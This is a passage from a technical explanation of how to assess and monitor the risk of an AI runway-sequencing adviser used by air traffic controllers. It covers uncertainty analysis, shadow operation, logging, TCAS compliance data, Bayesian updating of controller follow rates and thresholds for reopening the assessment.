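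For each parameter, the analyst estimates whether the assumed value is too high or too low, how uncertain it is, and how sensitive the risk is to it. A sensitivity of 0.67 means raising the parameter by 1% raises the risk by about 0.67%. If the parameter could be wrong by a factor of *l* in either direction and its sensitivity is *s*, the risk could be wrong by a factor of *l* to the power *s*.

The four-branch tree for the runway adviser has three inputs and a team error probability of 0.6%. With invented uncertainties:

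| Input | Assumed value | Could be wrong by a factor of | Sensitivity | Effect on team error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI error rate | 1% | 3 | 0.67 | Factor of 2.1 |
| Follow rate for wrong advice | 40% | 2 | 0.67 | Factor of 1.6 |
| Override rate for right advice | 0.2% | 5 | 0.33 | Factor of 1.7 |

The analyst combines the effects by taking their logarithms, squaring them, adding them and taking the square root. The result, converted back from a logarithm, is a factor of about 2.8, so the team error probability could plausibly range from 0.2% to 1.7%. The earlier stress test gave 3.4% with all three inputs at their worst values. The range here is narrower because three independent estimates are unlikely to be at their worst together. If the errors in the estimates share a cause, such as a test set with too little bad weather, the range is too narrow.

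Everdij and colleagues treat other differences as corrections. Experts estimate the chance that an assumption is false and how many times higher or lower the risk would be in that case. The correction is

1 + chance that the assumption is false × (change in risk − 1).

One assumption in their air traffic example was that a pilot's performance does not depend on the state of the controller or the technical systems. Based on the typical values for the categories the experts chose, the chance that this was false was 40%, and the risk would then be 2.25 times as high. The correction factor is 1 + 0.4 × 1.25 = 1.5, so this assumption alone made the simulated risk too low by about a third.

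In the example, two streams of aircraft flew in opposite directions at the same altitude, and the question was how far apart they should be. Everdij and colleagues listed 162 assumptions, 89 of them about parameter values. Experts judged that uncertainty in about 80% of the parameters would have a negligible effect on the risk, so the team could focus its extra simulations on the rest.

In the original simulation, the streams met the international safety target when they were about 25 kilometres apart. After the corrections, the expected risk at that distance was 3.5 times lower, which suggested that the streams could be about 4 kilometres closer. But the 95% interval ran from 12.2 times lower than the expected risk to 4.5 times higher. The upper end was about 1.3 times the original simulated risk, so the operation might narrowly miss the target even at 25 kilometres.

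The method makes doubts about a model explicit and shows which ones matter, but it still depends heavily on expert judgement. In this version, the structural assumptions shift the interval without widening it, even though experts can be very unsure about them. The method also cannot correct for a hazard missing from the list, because no one can calculate that correction.

### Can such a model be validated at all?

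Critics of quantitative risk assessment would say that these tests leave out the main question, the accident rate, which no trial before service can check. Planted errors test only the early stages of an accident, and experts have to judge the rest. If analysts can differ by a factor of 10 or more about what a trained crew will do, a result such as 1 in 50 million may be a judgement presented as a measurement.

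Alexander, a computer scientist at the University of York, notes that academics, engineers and public welfare campaigners have heavily criticised these assessments. Defenders often answer that the critics have bad assessments in mind, but Alexander calls telling good from bad "itself a black art". Goerlandt, Khakzad and Reniers (2017) reviewed the evidence that such analyses are valid for their stated purposes in *Validity and validation of safety-related quantitative risk analysis*. They point out that there is far less research on validity than one would expect for such widely used methods.

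The critics have the better argument about the absolute accident rate, but a model may be good enough for one purpose and not for another. Terje Aven's *Quantitative Risk Assessment* (2011) concludes that risk assessments do not generally meet scientific criteria for reliability and validity, although some do to a degree that depends on their aim. Comparing two designs is less demanding than predicting an accident rate, because many errors in the model affect the estimates for both designs alike.

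Stroeve and Blom (2005), in *Human performance modelling for accident risk assessment of active runway crossing operation*, used a simulation for this kind of comparison. A lost crew taxi towards a runway while another aircraft takes off, as in the later study of runway alerts. With everyone watching for conflicts and the alerts working, the collision risk was about 1 in 5,900. Removing the controller's monitoring raised the risk by about a third, while removing the taxiing pilot's raised it 55-fold. Moderate errors in the model could easily reverse the smaller difference, but probably not the larger one. The airport therefore has a reason to help taxiing pilots recognise a runway before it buys another alert for the tower.

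In the same simulation, Stroeve and Blom assumed that lost crews, who did not know they were approaching the runway, were 5.7 times less common than crews who knew but wrongly thought they could cross. The lost crews still accounted for more than four-fifths of the collision risk at a crossing 1,000 metres along the runway. This result depends on the assumed frequency, so an airport that wanted to use it would need to find out how often crews get lost.

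Rankings need testing too. In the international benchmark, many analyses ranked the tasks in an order that did not match how hard the crews found them. In Stroeve's comparison of TCAS II and ACAS Xa, which system ranked higher depended on the simulated pilots' timing. A ranking of two designs is especially doubtful when they differ in an input that nobody has measured.

Suppose a new version of the runway adviser cuts the AI's error rate from 1% to 0.5%. If controllers behave as before, team error falls from 0.6% to 0.4%. But controllers may trust the new version more. If they followed more than about 80% of its wrong advice, and overrode its correct advice as often as before, the new version would lose its advantage. A trial with 92 independent planted errors could probably rule out a follow rate of 80% if the true rate is 60%, but it could never confirm a collision rate of 1 in 50 million.

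## Checking the model against operational data

A simulator trial relies on assumptions about the traffic, weather and sensor faults that the AI adviser will encounter. Once the adviser is running at the real airport, the analyst can replace those assumptions with observations, even before any controller sees the advice.

### Shadow operation

In shadow operation, the adviser makes recommendations from live data while controllers work as usual without seeing them. Reviewers later compare the recommendations with what happened. The UK Civil Aviation Authority describes a TCAS trial that unintentionally came close to this. The organisers wanted crews to use the system fully, but apart from certification flights and two weeks of limited use, they could only record data. They still captured a number of events simultaneously on aircraft recorders and ground radar.

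Suppose the runway adviser makes 30,000 recommendations over 1,000 hours of shadow operation, and 3,000 of them concern gaps that are too short. At the invented error rates used earlier, the AI would be wrong about 30 of these gaps and the controllers about 150. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong about one or two gaps. If the same gaps were hard for both, as in the earlier example, both would be wrong in about 11. Shadow operation can therefore test the independence assumption as well as the AI's error rate.

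A comparison in which controllers do not see the AI's advice cannot measure how they respond to it. In the other 19 gaps where the AI was wrong, the controllers were right, but they had not read a recommendation to clear the departure. There are also no wrongful overrides to count, because the controllers had no advice to override. Reviewers also have to estimate what would have happened if the controller had followed the AI. That is fairly easy for a single gap but speculative for a whole sequence, because each change moves the aircraft behind it.

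### What to record in live use

Once controllers can see the advice, the airport needs a record of:

- **The advice:** what the display showed and when, including changes, withdrawals and the software version.
- **What the AI knew:** the speeds, positions and weather data it used, so that analysts can tell a bad input from a bad calculation.
- **What the controller did:** each instruction and its time. With a display like ISA's, the log should not count silence as acceptance.
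- **What happened:** the actual gap, any go-around and how close the aircraft came.
- **Who was right:** a judgement by reviewers who do not know what the AI advised or the controller did. They can watch a replay that stops at the moment of decision, and should be able to answer that either option was acceptable.

An analyst who does not know which software version sent an advisory message can misread it. EUROCONTROL's *ACAS Guide* (2025) explains that TCAS II and ACAS Xa report their advisories to the ground in messages that use the same bits with different meanings. Timing also matters, because radar data that update every 4 seconds are too coarse for the earlier runway example, in which the controller had only 5 seconds to spare.

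### Why the override rate is not enough

The easiest figure to extract from such a log is the override rate, which the FAA's published results for SMART leave out. But the same override rate can come from very different behaviour. Each row of this invented example covers 10,000 short gaps:

| Situation | Wrong advice followed | Wrong advice corrected | Right advice overridden | Total overrides | Team errors |
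|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 40 | 60 | 20 | 80 | 60 |
| More accurate AI, less trust | 18 | 12 | 68 | 80 | 86 |
| Less accurate AI, more trust | 140 | 60 | 20 | 80 | 160 |

The override rate is 0.8% in every row, although the last row has almost three times as many errors as the first. *The Role of Safety Management Systems* (Ziakkas, Bokas and Henneberry, 2026) suggests tracking trends in override rates and in conflicts between human and AI decisions as early warnings. A change in the override rate is a good reason to investigate, but a steady rate is only weak evidence that errors haven't increased.

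Reviewing only the overrides would also miss every joint error. In the original example, 40 of the 9,920 recommendations that the controller followed are joint errors, so a random sample of 500 of them would contain about two. The airport should therefore review every override, go-around and unusually small gap, and use a random sample to estimate what this selection misses.

### How pilots respond to TCAS

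TCAS provides the best existing record of how people respond to automated instructions in flight. Crews must follow an advisory unless doing so would endanger the aircraft, and the aircraft reports each advisory to the ground. *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022) used 12 months of radar data from the busiest part of European airspace, covering more than nine million flight hours.

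The standard 5-second response in safety studies also assumes that the pilot then changes the aircraft's vertical speed with an acceleration of 0.25 g. Allowing for some error in the radar data, Michalski and Drozdowski checked whether crews had achieved this 8 seconds after the advisory:

| Advisory | Number | Followed | Response too weak | No response or wrong direction | Response too strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
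| Climb or descend | 270 | 31% | 39% | 27% | 3% |
| Level off | 759 | 63% | 28% | 4% | 5% |
| Both kinds | 1,029 | 55% | 31% | 10% | 4% |

Stroeve assumed that 10% of crews would ignore a first advisory, which matches the share who did nothing or went the wrong way in the operational data. But that share was 27% for climb and descend advisories and 4% for level-off advisories, so a simulation that uses 10% throughout would underestimate it for the more demanding manoeuvres. A model in which crews either respond fully or not at all also leaves out weak responses, which were the most common result for climb and descend advisories.

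The measured compliance rate depends heavily on how "followed" is defined. Michalski and Drozdowski's original method checked the vertical speed after 8 seconds without allowing for reaction time, and found that crews followed only 38% of advisories. IFATCA's *TCAS Needs Your Help!*, a reminder to pilots and controllers, repeated that figure and added that 34% of crews had manoeuvred in the opposite direction. With the revised method, the opposite-direction figure fell to about 1%. If an aircraft is climbing at 1,500 feet per minute when TCAS tells it to descend, a pilot who responds exactly as the safety studies assume will still be climbing slightly after 8 seconds. The revised method seems fairer, and IATA's *Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS)*, a page from the airlines' trade association, recommends it to airlines for monitoring their own crews.

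Radar does not show why crews failed to comply. A EUROCONTROL and IATA survey of 3,800 pilots found that they had not followed 15% of advisories, most often because they could see the other aircraft. Fortune (2015) reported an earlier EUROCONTROL finding that about 25% of pilots failed to take the correct action. These figures can't show a trend because the studies defined compliance differently.

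An analyst should not copy any of these percentages into a model of the runway adviser. A TCAS advisory is a rare and urgent order, while the adviser makes a suggestion every two minutes. TCAS data also mostly cover cases where pilots rejected good instructions, so they are little help in estimating how often people follow bad ones. They are better used as a warning about relying on assumed responses. EUROCONTROL's guide calls pilot response the most important single factor in how well TCAS II performs. It also estimates that the system's logic cuts the risk of collision by a factor of about 20, but notes that this figure comes from models, not real traffic.

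### Updating the follow rate

Live data on wrong advice accumulate slowly, so the analyst needs to combine them with earlier evidence. The analyst can do this with a Bayesian update, which starts with a range of plausible values, called the prior, and adjusts it as results come in. For a follow rate, a convenient prior is the Beta distribution, Beta(*a*, *b*), which has a mean of *a*/(*a* + *b*). The analyst adds 1 to *a* each time wrong advice is followed and 1 to *b* each time it is rejected.

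Suppose the analyst summarises the simulator evidence as Beta(4, 6). This gives it the weight of ten cases, four of them follows, and a mean of 0.40. In live use, controllers then follow 4 of 20 wrong pieces of advice. The result is

Beta(4 + 4, 6 + 16) = Beta(8, 22), with a mean of 8/30 = 0.27.

The 95% range narrows from 14–70% to 13–44%. With the other rates unchanged, the estimated team error falls from 0.60% to 0.46%.

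The analyst has to judge how much weight to give the prior. In the earlier invented trial, controllers followed 38 of 92 planted errors. If the analyst gave each of those 92 cases the same weight as a live one, the updated mean would be (38 + 4)/(92 + 20) = 0.375. The lower weight makes sense if controllers may behave differently in a simulator, but the analyst should choose it before seeing the live results.

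The 20 cases should also come from separate episodes. At the earlier rate of 0.03 episodes an hour, collecting them would take about 670 hours.

### Errors that nobody reports

The update can be badly wrong if the airport finds some errors more easily than others. Suppose the AI gave wrong advice 40 times, and controllers followed it 16 times and rejected it 24 times. Controllers tend to notice the errors they reject, so the airport learns of 16 of the 24 errors they rejected but only 4 of the 16 they followed. Its records show 4 follows in 20 cases, as above, so the analyst lowers the estimate to 0.27 when the true rate is still 0.40.

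Ziakkas and colleagues warn that staff may be reluctant to challenge an AI system, or may not report a problem they consider technical. Their paper is conceptual and does not measure how often this happens. People also cannot report what they have not noticed. In two weeks of radar data, Michalski and Drozdowski found 696 airline flights, 0.6% of the total, with TCAS in a mode that warns of traffic but gives no instructions for avoiding it. They believe most of these crews had selected the wrong mode. The error is easy to miss because the display still shows other aircraft.

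An airport needs automatic recording to find such cases and voluntary reports to help explain them. It should not treat a fall in reports as proof of fewer errors.

### Learning from near misses

Analysts can use near misses to test the model's predictions for the stages before an accident. *The Adaptable and Resilient Safety System* (Prinzel, Krois and colleagues) notes that US accident rates were very low even as near misses increased significantly in 2023, with at least 46 reported in July. Rule breaches are an incomplete substitute for near misses. *Air Navigation Safety Performance A Drive to Move Beyond Compliance Metrics* (CANSO, the trade body for air traffic organisations, 2026) notes that aircraft can keep the required separation and still be at risk, while some breaches involve little danger. For the runway adviser, the time margin of every landing would be more informative than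 the number of go-arounds.

An older TCAS instruction shows how near-miss data can lead to a change. "Adjust vertical speed" told crews to climb or descend less steeply, but some did the opposite. Learmount's *Eurocontrol forced to reissue guidance on correct responses to anti-collision alerts* describes an Airbus A319 whose pilot responded by climbing much faster, which led to a near-collision. EUROCONTROL's *TCAS Safety Study* (2010) estimated the collision risk from the rate of such events, which was 3.8 per million flight hours in French data for 2004 and 2005, and the probability that one would end in a collision. Because the rate was observed, only the probability needed a model.

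Software version 7.1 replaced the instruction with "level off, level off". EASA's *CRD to NPA 2010-03* (2010), a response to comments on a proposed rule, found that voluntary adoption would bring limited safety gains. Europe later made the new version mandatory. In the radar study, only 1 of the 759 level-off responses went in the wrong direction under the revised method. This suggests the new wording helped, although the two studies counted events differently.

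### When old data stop applying

TCAS data are becoming dated. The European Union (2025) now allows large aircraft to carry ACAS Xa instead of TCAS II. In a European simulation of 12 million flight hours, ACAS Xa issued 638 advisories and TCAS II issued 1,624. Crews with the new system would get less practice with real advisories, and a different mix of them, so their compliance might not stay at 55%. Some Airbus aircraft can also follow advisories on autopilot. By September 2021, about a third of A330s and of A320-family aircraft had this function enabled, so a good response from one of these aircraft may not be evidence of how the pilot behaves.

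The airport should ask which of the adviser's figures a change affects:

- **New AI software** calls for a new AI error rate, and possibly a new follow rate.
- **A new display or procedure for accepting advice** makes the old follow and override rates unreliable, but the AI's error rate may still hold.
- **A different mix of traffic or weather** may only require the analyst to reweight the existing error rates, unless it takes the AI outside its operating domain.

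For a small change, the analyst can keep the old data but give them less weight. Dividing both numbers in Beta(8, 22) by four gives Beta(2, 5.5), which has the same mean but a much wider spread. The airport can also run the new version in shadow operation while controllers use the old one, and compare the two versions' errors on the same traffic.

### Thresholds for reopening the assessment

The airport should decide before launch what would make it reopen the risk assessment, because agreeing on a limit will be harder once people depend on the adviser. Some single events should be enough to reopen it, such as a joint error that only a flight crew caught, or a kind of wrong advice that the model leaves out.

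Other thresholds depend on counts. The earlier model predicted 9 episodes of wrong advice in a 300-hour month. If the airport reopens the assessment whenever a month has 18 or more, random variation will cause a false alarm in about 6% of years. If the true rate doubles, the count will reach 18 in about half of all months, and there is about a 90% chance that it will do so at least once in three months. A threshold of 16 would detect the doubling sooner, but would cause a false alarm in almost a quarter of years.

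There should also be a lower threshold. If the model is right, the probability of a month without any episodes is about 1 in 8,000, so such a month more likely means that the adviser has improved or that the airport has stopped finding its errors.

During its investigation, the airport can return the adviser to shadow operation and keep measuring its errors without exposing traffic to them. But the airport needs to check regularly that controllers can still sequence traffic without the adviser, so that switching it off does not create a new hazard.
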